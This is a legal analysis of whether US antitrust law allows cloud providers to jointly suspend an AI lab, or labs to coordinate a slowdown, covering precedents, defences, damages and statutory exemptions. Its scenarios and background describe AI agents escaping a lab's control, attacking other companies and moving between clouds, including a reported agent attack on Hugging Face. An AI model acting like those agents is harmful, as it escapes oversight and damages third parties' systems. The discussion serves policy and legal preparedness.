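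The plaintiffs accuse the four companies of agreeing to slow their own development. Google and SpaceX also rent computers to Anthropic, but the plaintiffs are suing them as labs that compete with it. The suit therefore concerns an alleged pause agreement, not a joint halt by compute providers. The subscribers' earlier suit against Microsoft did concern the supply of compute.

The plaintiffs rely mainly on what the companies' leaders said publicly on September 12. That day Amodei published his proposal for coordination among labs, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with it. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

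Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* adds that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to a July statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It says the labs signed the statement. If this was "Pacing the Frontier", which individual employees signed that month, the plaintiffs would still have to connect the signatures to the companies' decisions.

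The plaintiffs accept that AI development may need to slow for safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or a federal agency for regulation, or asking for an antitrust exemption. Their complaint is that competitors made the decision among themselves.

Because the executives spoke in public, the plaintiffs can easily prove what they said, but it will be harder to prove that the statements were commitments. An executive who agrees that the industry should slow down may only be expressing an opinion, while one who promises to slow down if competitors do too is much closer to the toy makers. In his reply, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The plaintiffs can present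 this as a plan to act with competitors, but OpenAI can say it meant safety work it could do alone.

Evidence that the labs slowed down after September 12 would strengthen the case, but the plaintiffs would have to distinguish that slowdown from pauses with other causes, such as OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack.

SpaceXAI tried to separate the claims against it from the rest of the case. The plaintiffs opposed this on October 27, along with its efforts to invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By November 16 the judge had refused to separate the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling keeps the claims against all four companies together, which helps plaintiffs who need to show how each company's statements related to the others', but it does not decide whether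 the defendants made an agreement.

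## How a US court would judge a joint halt

A lab that proves its providers agreed to suspend it must still show that the agreement was illegal, and much depends on how the court classifies the agreement. The lab could call it a group boycott or an output restriction. A court can apply the per se rule to either, and it would then not consider evidence that the lab was dangerous. The providers would therefore argue for the rule of reason, under which that evidence might count.

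### How the boycott rule narrowed

Klor's was a small appliance shop in San Francisco, next door to a Broadway-Hale department store. It alleged that Broadway-Hale had persuaded well-known manufacturers and their distributors to stop selling to it, or to sell only on bad terms. The defendants answered that hundreds of other shops sold the same appliances, so the public had not been harmed. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), the Supreme Court rejected this defense, holding that a group boycott was illegal even if the victim's business was so small that its loss made little difference to the economy.

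In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court held that dress designers could not jointly refuse to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, even if the copying was unlawful. Cloud providers that together cut off a lab for breaking the law would face the same objection, that enforcing the law is the government's job.

In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange ordered its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to two Texas securities firms, much as a provider might close an account, and would not say why. The Court held that this would ordinarily have been illegal per se. Federal law gave the exchange some power to regulate its members, which compute providers have no equivalent of. Even with that power, the exchange could not cut off the firms without notice or a chance to respond.

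The Court narrowed the rule in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers had expelled one member, Pacific, without a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative but lost its share of the profits, which had come to about $10,000 in 1978, according to the U.S. Supreme Court. The justices refused to apply the per se rule. For it to apply, the plaintiff must show that the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something essential for effective competition, according to Lexplug's *Northwest Wholesale Stationers, Inc. v. Pacific Stationery & Printing Co. Case Brief*.

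The opinion also said that the boycotts that still deserve per se treatment are usually joint efforts to disadvantage a competitor by cutting off a supply or market it needs. The companies involved often dominate their market and usually have no plausible argument that the boycott makes the market work better. A boycott need not have all of these features to be illegal per se.

A year later the Court warned against expanding the category. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had refused to send X-rays to insurers, which used them to check whether treatment was necessary. The Court said the per se rule generally applied to companies with market power that boycott suppliers or customers to discourage them from dealing with a competitor. It judged the dentists under the rule of reason instead, and they still lost. They had withheld a service their customers wanted, and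 the Court rejected their argument that insurers would misuse the X-rays and harm patients.

The per se boycott rule also requires an agreement between competitors. In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), a unanimous Supreme Court held that the rule does not cover a single buyer's decision to use one seller rather than another. A provider that dropped a lab at the request of its own chip supplier would therefore probably avoid the rule, but two competing clouds that dropped the lab together could not rely on that case.

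If Google and Microsoft jointly suspended Anthropic, the suspension would have most of the features listed in *Northwest*, since both companies compete with Anthropic and are among the largest sellers of compute. A halt by two specialist GPU clouds would less clearly be a boycott because it would not disadvantage a competitor of theirs. In either case, the providers' best argument for the rule of reason is that they had a plausible justification. That argument is much easier to make during an attack than before one.

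### The output-restriction label

The main case on output is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The NCAA, which governs American college sports, limited how many football games each college could show on television. The Supreme Court said that competitors' agreements to limit output are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason because colleges must agree on some rules to have a game at all. It still found the television limit unlawful because the limit left viewers with fewer games and raised the price broadcasters paid.

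Compute providers can't easily use this exception, because Amazon and Google can each rent out machines without agreeing on anything. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, cites the same opinion in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) for another exception, for arrangements with which courts have little experience. But the Court said in that opinion that inexperience was not the reason for its decision. It did emphasise the need for experience in *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), when it refused to apply the per se rule to a new kind of music licence. Providers could fairly argue that no court has considered a joint halt of an AI lab.

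Halting one lab does not fit the output-restriction label well. The providers can rent the idle machines to someone else, so they may sell as much compute as before. The halted lab produces less, but many of its users can switch to another lab's model. If the limit covered every lab's training, users would have no unrestricted lab to switch to. According to the Los Angeles Times, subscribers suing four labs allege something close to this, an agreement that progress should be slower than competition would make it.

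### Radiant Burners

The old case that most resembles a joint halt began in July 1957, when Radiant Burners filed its *Complaint*. The company made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and appliance makers, tested burners and put a seal of approval on those that passed. Radiant submitted its burner twice and did not get the seal.

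Radiant alleged that the tests were not objective and that competing burner makers influenced them. It also alleged that two utilities, Peoples Gas and Northern Illinois Gas, refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. Customers would not buy a burner they couldn't get gas for. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, Radiant was suing the association and ten of its members: the two utilities, two pipeline companies and six burner makers.

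The trial judge dismissed the case, and the appeals court agreed. The appeals court saw no boycott, so it held that Radiant had to show harm to the public. Radiant had not alleged that sales of gas burners had fallen noticeably or that the public had lost a better product. The U.S. Supreme Court (1961) reversed in a short, unsigned opinion. Relying on *Klor's*, it held that Radiant did not have to show public harm, because the alleged refusal to supply gas was the kind of restraint that Congress had already condemned. The Court added that Radiant could not sell its burners, "whatever may be their virtues", if customers could not buy gas for them. The federal government supported Radiant, according to the list of lawyers published with the opinion.

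The American Gas Association (1960) gave a more innocent explanation in its brief. Its standard required metal in a part that Radiant made of ceramic. Radiant disputed the standard, but it did not claim that its burner met the standard or that the association had approved competitors' burners that failed it. The utilities had refused to supply gas partly because a city ordinance allowed only burners that the association had approved or equivalent ones. The association also argued that it had only controlled the use of its own certification mark and given its honest opinion of the burner.

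The Supreme Court did not discuss any of these points. It was deciding only whether Radiant's complaint could proceed, so it assumed the allegations were true. The parties then spent years fighting over documents. In *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. American Gas Association* (1962), the trial judge ruled that a company could not keep its communications with its lawyers confidential. An appeals court reversed that ruling, and the Supreme Court declined to review the reversal in December 1963. By then, more than six years after Radiant sued, no court had decided whether its burner was safe.

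The case is closely analogous to compute. Gas corresponds to computing power, the seal to a safety evaluation, and the burner maker to the lab. The competitors that allegedly influenced the tests correspond to providers with their own AI models. If several providers agreed to serve only labs that had passed a common safety test, a lab that failed could make many of the same claims as Radiant.

The case is a weaker precedent than it first appears. The Court decided it long before *Northwest*, so a lab today would also have to show market power or control of something essential. That would probably be easier to show for two gas utilities in their own service areas than for a few cloud providers in a national market. The case is also quite different from a three-day suspension of a lab to stop an attack, because the utilities' refusal had no end date and nobody claimed that Radiant's burners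 were an immediate danger.

Courts have also become more tolerant of private safety standards, though less so when companies enforce them together. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. The Court noted that such standards can benefit consumers if the association bases them on expert judgment and prevents members with a financial interest from biasing them. In a footnote citing *Radiant Burners*, it added that courts scrutinize joint enforcement of a standard more strictly than agreement on the standard itself. Providers would therefore be safer if they agreed on a test but decided separately what to do about a lab that failed it.

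### Safety as a defense

The main obstacle to a safety defense is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would encourage cheap, careless work and endanger the public. This was a serious argument, because a badly designed bridge can kill people.

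The Supreme Court rejected the society's safety argument without deciding whether price competition made bridges less safe. Under the rule of reason, a court asks how an agreement affects competition, and Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. The society was arguing that competition itself was dangerous, which the Court called a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

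The Supreme Court also rejected a worthy cause as a defense in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). Private lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that higher fees would give defendants better lawyers. The Court accepted that their cause might have been good but still held the boycott illegal per se. The lawyers wanted more money from their customer, however, while providers halting a dangerous lab may want only to stop the danger.

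Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applies these principles to a pause agreement among labs. Like Holland & Knight, he thinks such an agreement risks per se treatment as a naked output restriction. Even under the rule of reason, he doubts that a court would accept that competition is too dangerous for one industry. He also points out that an effective pause needs commitments, notices, compliance checks and consequences for cheating, all of which help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

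A detailed written plan for a joint halt would make the halt more reliable, but it would also be the best evidence against the providers that signed it. The plan could also help their defense if it showed that they had limited the halt to what the danger required.

But *Professional Engineers* does not rule out every safety argument. Providers stopping an attack can argue that one customer is damaging their machines and attacking their other customers, and that nobody wants to buy cloud services from a company that can't stop it. This argument doesn't require them to claim that competition among labs is bad. A court could treat a more secure cloud as a better product, which is a benefit to competition. Providers that fear what a future model might do would have much more trouble making this argument.

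Felstead allows that a court might be more sympathetic to a pause triggered by independent testing, because the risks from frontier AI may be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not the labs' customers. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, has argued that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate safety collaboration. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the agencies' main model for such collaboration, a 2014 policy on sharing information about cyber threats, does not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate on the pace of development, output or release dates.

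### Four arguments about cooperation and safety

Under the ancillary restraints doctrine, competitors may limit competition between themselves if the limit is subordinate and reasonably necessary to a useful joint project. In *Aya Healthcare v. AMN Healthcare* (2021), two agencies that supplied travelling nurses worked together to fill hospital jobs, and Aya promised not to recruit AMN's employees. The Ninth Circuit judged the promise under the rule of reason because AMN could cooperate more freely without fear of losing its staff.

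Providers could rely on the doctrine if they were jointly investigating an attack that was moving between their clouds. A short suspension would help them find the intruding agents and keep those agents from moving to a provider that had not yet acted. The suspension would be part of the investigation and would naturally end with it. The doctrine would not apply if the providers' only joint project were cutting off the lab.

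John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the labs have made this argument harder by calling publicly for a slowdown. According to the French technology site Clubic, he would have preferred them to emphasise joint work on safety protocols, with slower releases as a consequence. But what the companies do matters more than how they describe it, and a joint safety project that produced only a halt would convince few judges.

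*Wilk v. American Medical Association* offers a more direct defense, based on patient safety. The association had declared it unethical for doctors to work with chiropractors, whom it considered unscientific. Chiropractors sued, and in 1983 the Seventh Circuit refused to apply the per se rule. It allowed the association to defend itself by proving that its concern for scientific patient care was genuine and reasonable, that this concern was its main motive, and that it could not have addressed the concern in a way less harmful to competition.

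The association still lost. The trial judge accepted that its concern was genuine and its main motive. But the association failed to prove that the concern had been reasonable throughout the boycott, or that a less restrictive approach, such as educating the public, would not have worked. The appeals court upheld that decision in 1990. *Wilk* is a useful guide to what providers would need to prove, but it does not bind courts in California or Washington. The court also based the defense on a doctor's responsibility to individual patients. A cloud provider's responsibility to its other customers may be similar, but a general concern for humanity is much less so.

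David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, makes a bolder argument. Clubic reports that he wrote on LinkedIn that agreements to prevent catastrophic risks increase output and promote competition, and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects them. His point is that companies and customers can produce and buy very little after a catastrophe. A halt therefore increases expected output if

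D < Δp × L

where D is the value of the output lost in the halt, L is the value of the output that the catastrophe would destroy, and Δp is how much the halt reduces the probability of the catastrophe.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a three-day halt costs $493 million in lost output and an attack would cost $10 billion. The halt is worthwhile if it makes the attack at least 4.9 percentage points less likely. If a limit on all frontier training cost $20 billion and reduced the probability of a catastrophe by the same amount, the catastrophe would have to cost about $400 billion for the limit to be worthwhile. Someone who expects AI to cause a much larger disaster could easily justify the limit.

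Lawrence's argument faces a problem in court because almost any restriction passes if L is large enough, and nobody can measure Δp for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. Courts also tend to look for benefits in the market that the agreement restricts. In *United States v. Topco* (1972), the Supreme Court said that judges and private companies may not sacrifice competition in one part of the economy for more competition in another. Lawrence's argument is strongest when the attack would damage cloud services, because the halt then protects output in the same market.

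Roger Alford, a law professor and former deputy head of the division, warns about the opposite problem. According to Clubic, he thinks labs could face antitrust liability if they agreed *not* to deploy safety measures, because the law bars competitors from agreeing to leave their products unimproved. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for this sort of conduct, after they worked together on exhaust-cleaning technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

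Alford's concern also applies to a joint halt. If providers agree to suspend a lab only when it fails a particular test, and not to act on other evidence, they stop competing on safety, because none of them can attract cautious customers with stricter rules. A common standard is easier to defend if each provider remains free to be stricter.

### A 72-hour halt during an attack

Suppose the invented lab has lost control of AI agents that are attacking other companies from machines at providers A and B, and some have begun moving to C. The lab can't stop them. The three providers agree to suspend the lab at the same time for 72 hours. They share only technical evidence, and each decides separately what to do afterwards.

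The lab would cite *Klor's* and *Radiant Burners* and ask the court to apply the per se rule. That argument is reasonable, since the providers compete with one another and have cut off something the lab needs. But a judge would probably use the rule of reason, because the providers have an obvious justification and a short deadline, and courts have never seen a similar case.

Under that test, as the Supreme Court described it in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the lab must first show substantial harm to competition. It would have trouble doing so, because its users can turn to other labs during the three-day halt, and most competitors couldn't take lasting advantage of its absence in that time. If the lab did show enough harm, the providers would have to identify a benefit to competition, such as protecting other cloud customers. The lab could then argue that the providers could have achieved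 the same benefit with less harm.

That last step would probably be the main dispute. The lab would argue that the providers needed to close only the accounts the agents were using. The providers would need records showing that they had tried this or had good reason to think it would fail. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court said that antitrust law does not require anything close to the mildest possible measure, and it warned judges not to second-guess reasonable business decisions.

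The providers would also have to explain why they needed an *agreement*. A could have halted alone, and B and C could have done the same once they saw the evidence. Their best answer is that they had to halt at the same time because the agents would have used any delay to move. That answer is much weaker without evidence that the agents were moving.

The providers could lose the case if the facts were slightly different. If they suspended the lab for three months, its users might leave permanently, and competitors would have time to replace it. If their evidence was a worrying test score instead of an attack in progress, they would have little reason to act before the lab could respond. If the lab had offered to shut down the agents itself and could have done so within an hour, a 72-hour halt of all its work would look unnecessary.

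Who benefits from the halt would also matter a lot, as it would for a provider acting alone. A court would be suspicious if the providers halted one lab but ignored the same behavior at another lab in which they owned shares. It would be less suspicious if they kept capacity available for the halted lab's return.

### An open-ended cap on training

Suppose the same providers agree not to rent any lab a cluster above a certain size until every provider thinks frontier training is safe. Holland & Knight notes that Amodei's September proposal included possible limits on training compute, though he proposed them for labs rather than cloud providers.

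This agreement would probably be illegal per se. Like the limit on televised football, it caps what competitors may sell. It restricts the compute labs can buy and the models they can develop with it. The ancillary restraints doctrine would not help the providers, because no joint project needs the cap. Because the cap covers labs that have caused no harm, the providers would have to argue that competition to train larger models is itself too dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that kind of argument in *Professional Engineers*.

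The rule of reason would probably lead to the same result. Plaintiffs could show that labs had trained fewer or smaller models, and the providers would struggle to identify a benefit to competition. The subscribers suing the four labs have already suggested a less restrictive alternative, which is for each company to make its own products safe. They argue that a coordinated slowdown "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability", according to Tom's Hardware.

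The cap would also give labs that train in their own data centres an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic. Extending it to those labs' own training would remove this advantage but restrict output more broadly. The broader cap might even be profitable for all the companies it covered, since each would save the cost of building the next large cluster without worrying that a competitor would build one.

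Stronger evidence would help the providers less here than in the 72-hour case. Even if a judge accepted an excellent study showing that models above a certain size tend to escape human control, the judge could still conclude that only Congress can restrict competition for that reason. A fixed end date would make the cap easier to defend, but the Trial Lawyers' boycott was illegal even though it lasted only about two weeks.

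The plaintiffs could also ask for an injunction to end the cap, possibly within weeks. A 72-hour halt might be over before a judge could hold a full hearing, so the parties would mostly argue about damages.

### What losing could cost

Suppose the invented lab has revenue of $60 billion a year, or about $164 million a day. A complete three-day halt would cost it about $493 million in revenue. If 40 percent of that would have been profit, after subtracting the costs the lab avoided during the halt, its lost profit is about $197 million, which the court would triple to about $592 million. Tripling applies whether the court finds the agreement illegal per se or under the rule of reason.

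The lab might be able to keep part of its service running. The table is based on three assumptions: the lab gives all its remaining capacity to the service, the service needs 50 percent of the lab's total capacity to run at full size, and revenue falls in proportion.

| What happens for three days | Lost revenue | Lost profit | After tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service stops completely | $493 million | $197 million | $592 million |
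| A, B and C halt, and the service runs at 30% | $345 million | $138 million | $414 million |
| A and B halt, and the service runs at 70% | $148 million | $59 million | $178 million |
| A and C halt, and the service runs at 80% | $99 million | $39 million | $118 million |

These amounts could be too high, because subscribers who have already paid for the month may not ask for refunds after a three-day outage. They could also be too low, because losing a large company to another model over the outage could cost the lab years of revenue. The lab would have to prove such losses with reasonable evidence, and the providers would argue that the attack itself caused some of them.

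Even a successful defense would be expensive. Clubic notes that such a government investigation can last years and require millions of pages of documents, and that investigators may take devices from hundreds of employees. Felstead adds that state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to, so any informal reassurance from Washington would offer less protection.

Suppose C supplies 20 percent of the lab's capacity and joins A and B in a halt that stops the service completely. A and B then settle for $50 million each. Courts generally triple the damages before subtracting settlements, and each provider may be liable for the whole judgment, so C could still owe about $492 million plus the lab's legal fees.

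## Existing US exemptions and defences

If an exemption covered a joint halt, the providers would not have to persuade a judge that the halt helped competition. US law has several exemptions and defences for competitors that work together, but none was designed for cutting off an AI lab, and courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly. The closest are the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects much of what providers might tell one another about an attack, and Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which could protect the halt itself if the federal government had organised it beforehand.

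### Sharing information about an attack

Under the cybersecurity Act, an exchange of cyber threat indicators or defensive measures between two or more private companies "shall not be considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). An indicator is technical information about a threat, such as the address an attack came from or the method it used to get past a security control. A defensive measure detects, prevents or reduces a threat to a computer system.

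The exemption also covers help with preventing, investigating or mitigating a threat. Companies can rely on it without permission or registration. They must be acting for a cybersecurity purpose and must first remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat.

In the hypothetical attack that spreads from provider A to B and C, A's factual warning on Monday afternoon fits this exemption well. It is less clear whether the exemption would protect B if B closed the lab's accounts because A asked it to. B could argue that closing them was a form of help, since the agents might otherwise have moved to B's machines. But the Act bars courts from reading it to permit boycotts, market allocation or monopolisation, or exchanges of prices, customer lists or plans for future competition.

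The lab would call the joint closure a boycott. The providers could reply that the Supreme Court now applies the boycott rule mainly to joint efforts to disadvantage a competitor, and that a short suspension to stop an attack is not such an effort. This argument is respectable, but no court appears to have considered it.

The Act covers only threats to computer systems and the information on them. That includes an attack by a lab's agents, but not a training run that might produce a model able to help design a pathogen, however alarming the evidence. The Act also does not change existing contracts, so a provider would still need a contractual reason to suspend the lab.

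Felstead sees some merit in the argument that AI labs could already use the Act to share safety research. He still thinks Congress should add an express provision on AI, because the current wording leaves too much doubt.

### An Act that keeps expiring

Congress originally enacted the cybersecurity Act for ten years. It expired on September 30, 2025, during a government shutdown, and Congress did not renew it until November 12, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). The renewal expired on January 30, 2026. After another lapse, a funding law of February 3 extended the Act to September 30, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* reports. The latest stopgap, which President Trump signed on September 2, extended it to December 11, 2026.

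The exemption was therefore still in force at the start of December 2026, with less than two weeks left. Congress had not agreed on the next funding bill when it returned on November 30, but CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* said another stopgap funding bill seemed inevitable. A longer renewal could also come through a defense bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed a version that would keep the Act in force through 2035, but the Senate's version stalled in July. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has held up a long-term renewal because he wants it to address free speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

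If the Act lapses, it still protects whatever companies shared while it was in force. But a provider that discovers an attack during a lapse has to rely on ordinary antitrust law. A factual warning would probably still be legal, as the Supreme Court's decision on the cement makers suggests. However, the provider's lawyers might want to review the warning before anyone sends it, and an attack may not leave time for that.

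A lapse could also disrupt the channels for sharing warnings. Business groups told House leaders in July that Gold Eagle depends on the Act's protections. Gold Eagle is a new Treasury clearinghouse where companies and agencies find and fix vulnerabilities together.

### Section 708 of the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government bring competitors together to write a voluntary agreement that helps provide for the national defense. The companies can then adopt plans of action, which are documented methods for carrying out the agreement.

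An agreement to withhold a service would be an unusual use of Section 708, which the FTC describes as a limited exemption for agreements that solve production and distribution problems, such as making ships available to the military in an emergency. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, agreements had to work through preparedness programs and the expansion of productive capacity until Congress removed that wording in 2009. Nothing in the current text excludes an agreement that works by cutting off supply. The Act's definition of national defense includes the protection of critical infrastructure, so an agreement to stop AI agents from attacking hospitals or power networks could plausibly qualify.

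The government has to start the process. The president must first find that there may be a direct threat to the country's defense or to its preparations for an emergency. The president can delegate the later steps to a Senate-confirmed official. That official must consult the attorney general and the FTC at least ten days before approaching any company, and needs the attorney general's approval to do so.

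The companies then meet to write the agreement. The official chairs each meeting, and representatives of the attorney general and the FTC attend. The official must normally announce each meeting seven days ahead and keep a full transcript. Interested outsiders may attend unless the official closes the meeting, for example to protect secret information. A lab could therefore ask to attend while its suppliers planned how to suspend it. The participants must also be reasonably representative of their industry, so Google and Amazon probably could not write the agreement by themselves.

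Before a Section 708 agreement takes effect, the official must certify in writing that it is necessary and send a copy to Congress. Also before it takes effect, the attorney general, after consulting the FTC, must find that the purpose could not reasonably be achieved through a less anticompetitive agreement or without any agreement, and officials must publish that finding. A court applying the rule of reason to a joint halt would ask much the same question, but only after the halt had happened.

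An approved agreement lasts five years and can be renewed. The government can change or end it at any time, and the companies lose protection for anything they do afterward.

### The COVID-19 agreement and the time it took

The government used Section 708 during the COVID-19 pandemic to help companies produce and distribute medical supplies. On March 27, 2020, President Trump authorised health officials to arrange voluntary agreements. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) published a draft on May 19 and held a public meeting two days later. The final agreement took effect on August 17, nearly five months after the president's order.

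The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) describes a committee that FEMA proposed. Officials and companies would share information about shortages, identify the most urgent needs and cooperate on manufacturing and distribution. A FEMA official would chair the committee. Companies could use the antitrust defense only for actions that the chair or another designated official had overseen and approved, and not for anything they did before joining or after leaving.

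The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 lasted about three days. Even working much faster than in 2020, officials could not have written a new agreement in that time under the normal procedure, because the consultation alone takes ten days.

If an event degrades or destroys critical infrastructure, the president can shorten the process by personally determining that a specific agreement or plan is necessary to deal with it. The official can then skip the ten-day consultation, and the president can publish the necessary notices as soon as practicable. The text still requires the attorney general's approval and the written finding that no less restrictive arrangement would work. This shortcut also seems to be available only after the damage has begun.

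Section 708 would therefore be most useful if the government prepared for a halt in advance. A standing agreement could specify the evidence that justifies a suspension, the official who must authorise it, and the conditions for restoring service. Providers could then act within hours of an official's decision. The agreement would have to be fairly specific, because the defence covers only actions that the approved agreement specifies or that fall within its scope. The president or a designated official must also have authorised and actively supervised the arrangement.

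Agencies other than FEMA can also prepare agreements. The Energy Department has its own rules for doing so in the Code of Federal Regulations. There is no public record of any agency starting work on an agreement about halting AI labs.

### What Section 708 would protect

Section 708 gives a company a defense, so the lab could still sue and demand documents. The company would have to prove that it followed the statute, the regulations and the agreement. It would lose the defense if the lab showed that the company had acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws. Google could face that accusation if it used an approved halt to win customers for Gemini.

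The original 1950 law was much more generous, letting the president give companies immunity for anything they did at his request under a voluntary agreement. Congress replaced that immunity with the present defense in 1975, after a Senate report insisted on narrower language, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

The defense applies to civil and criminal claims under federal antitrust law and to claims under similar state laws, but probably not to claims under state consumer protection laws. Subscribers who lost access to a halted lab's model might therefore try to sue the providers for unfair business practices, although they would need a state law that fit their complaint.

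Section 708 also provides a defense for breach of contract. A provider can argue that its breach resulted predominantly from action it took in an emergency to carry out an approved agreement. It must still reduce the damage as far as possible, for example by preserving the lab's files and restoring service promptly. With this defense, a provider could join a halt even if its contract with the lab gave it no right to suspend service.

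The defense less clearly protects the provider's future income. The provider could use it to answer a lawsuit for breach, but the text does not directly address whether a lab could still treat the suspension as a reason to end its minimum spending commitments.

### Section 708 and the Act's expiry date

Most of the Defense Production Act was due to expire on December 11, 2026, the same day as the cybersecurity Act, but Section 708 was not. The U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* excludes it from the expiry clause, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) confirms this. The latest stopgap left the exclusion unchanged because it only replaced one date with another, according to the bill text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026).

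If the rest of the Act lapsed, Section 708 would remain in force without a definition of its most important term, national defense, because that definition is in the part that expires. A lab challenging the halt would then have an extra argument that stopping an AI system had nothing to do with national defense.

A bill to rewrite the Act, H.R. 7688, would extend its expiring parts to September 2031 and expand its definition of national defense, with an emphasis on public health events. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April. By mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill.

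### Research ventures

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects competitors that do research or produce something together. Congress passed the first version in 1984 because it feared that antitrust lawsuits were discouraging joint research. A court must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss instead of three times that amount. A defendant can also recover its legal fees if the claim was frivolous or in bad faith.

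These terms would be valuable to providers that halted a lab. For the invented lab that lost $197 million of profit in a complete three-day halt, they would reduce the judgment from $592 million to $197 million. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the services a member provides outside the venture. Each provider already rents computers to labs on its own, so an agreement to stop renting them to one lab almost certainly falls under this exclusion, even if the providers register it as research.

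The Act could protect some of the preparation. Its definition of a joint venture includes theoretical analysis, experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. Providers could form such a venture to study how escaped agents move between clouds, or to develop a way to suspend a workload without destroying its files. Each provider would then have to decide separately whether to use the results against a particular lab.

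Felstead proposes that Congress amend the Act to allow output restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, under a transparent and time-limited procedure. He had in mind labs pausing their own research. An amendment would need different wording to cover compute providers, because they would be restricting a customer's work.

### Asking the government to stop a lab

Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, competitors may jointly ask the government to act, even if they hope its action will hurt a rival. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would restrict trucking companies. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not prohibit the campaign, even though the railroads wanted to weaken their competitors. The Court applied the same principle to lobbying of federal officials in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*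 (1965).

Amazon, Google and Microsoft could therefore write a joint letter asking the Commerce Department to stop a dangerous training run. If the department ordered the lab to stop, the lab could not recover damages from the providers under the Sherman Act for harm the order caused. The providers can rely on this protection now, without new legislation.

The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which shields joint petitioning of the government from antitrust liability, would not protect competing providers if they suspended the lab while they waited for an answer. Providers that halted a lab to press Congress for regulation would be in much the same position as the Washington lawyers whose boycott for higher fees the Supreme Court held illegal.

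The protection also disappears if the request is a sham. The Court explained in *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991) that a request is a sham when the petitioner uses the government process itself as a weapon and has no real interest in the result. Providers that repeatedly filed baseless safety complaints to scare away a lab's investors might lose their immunity, while a mistaken complaint made in good faith would be much safer.

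### State programs and federal regulation

A state can replace competition with regulation in part of its economy. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), California raisin growers had to sell much of their crop through a state program that kept prices up. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to the state's own program. Private companies can also use this state-action immunity if they act under a clearly expressed state policy and the state actively supervises their conduct.

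An official title is not enough to establish active supervision. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a state board controlled by practising dentists with a financial interest in the result told cheaper teeth-whitening businesses to stop work. The Court denied the board immunity because no disinterested state official had reviewed its decision. A state committee of cloud providers that decided which labs were safe would have the same defect unless an independent official could review and reject its decisions.

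No state appears to have a program that authorises providers to halt a lab together. Creating one would require legislation, and an official's approval of a halt could not substitute for a state policy. Only states can confer state-action immunity, so a federal agency cannot.

Federal regulation sometimes displaces antitrust law even if Congress has not expressly said so. Investors in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007) accused leading investment banks of agreeing to make buyers of newly listed shares pay inflated commissions or buy more shares later at higher prices. The Supreme Court dismissed the antitrust claims because they were clearly incompatible with securities law. It considered whether a regulator had power over the conduct, whether it used that power, whether antitrust courts might impose conflicting rules, and whether the conduct was central to what the regulator supervised.

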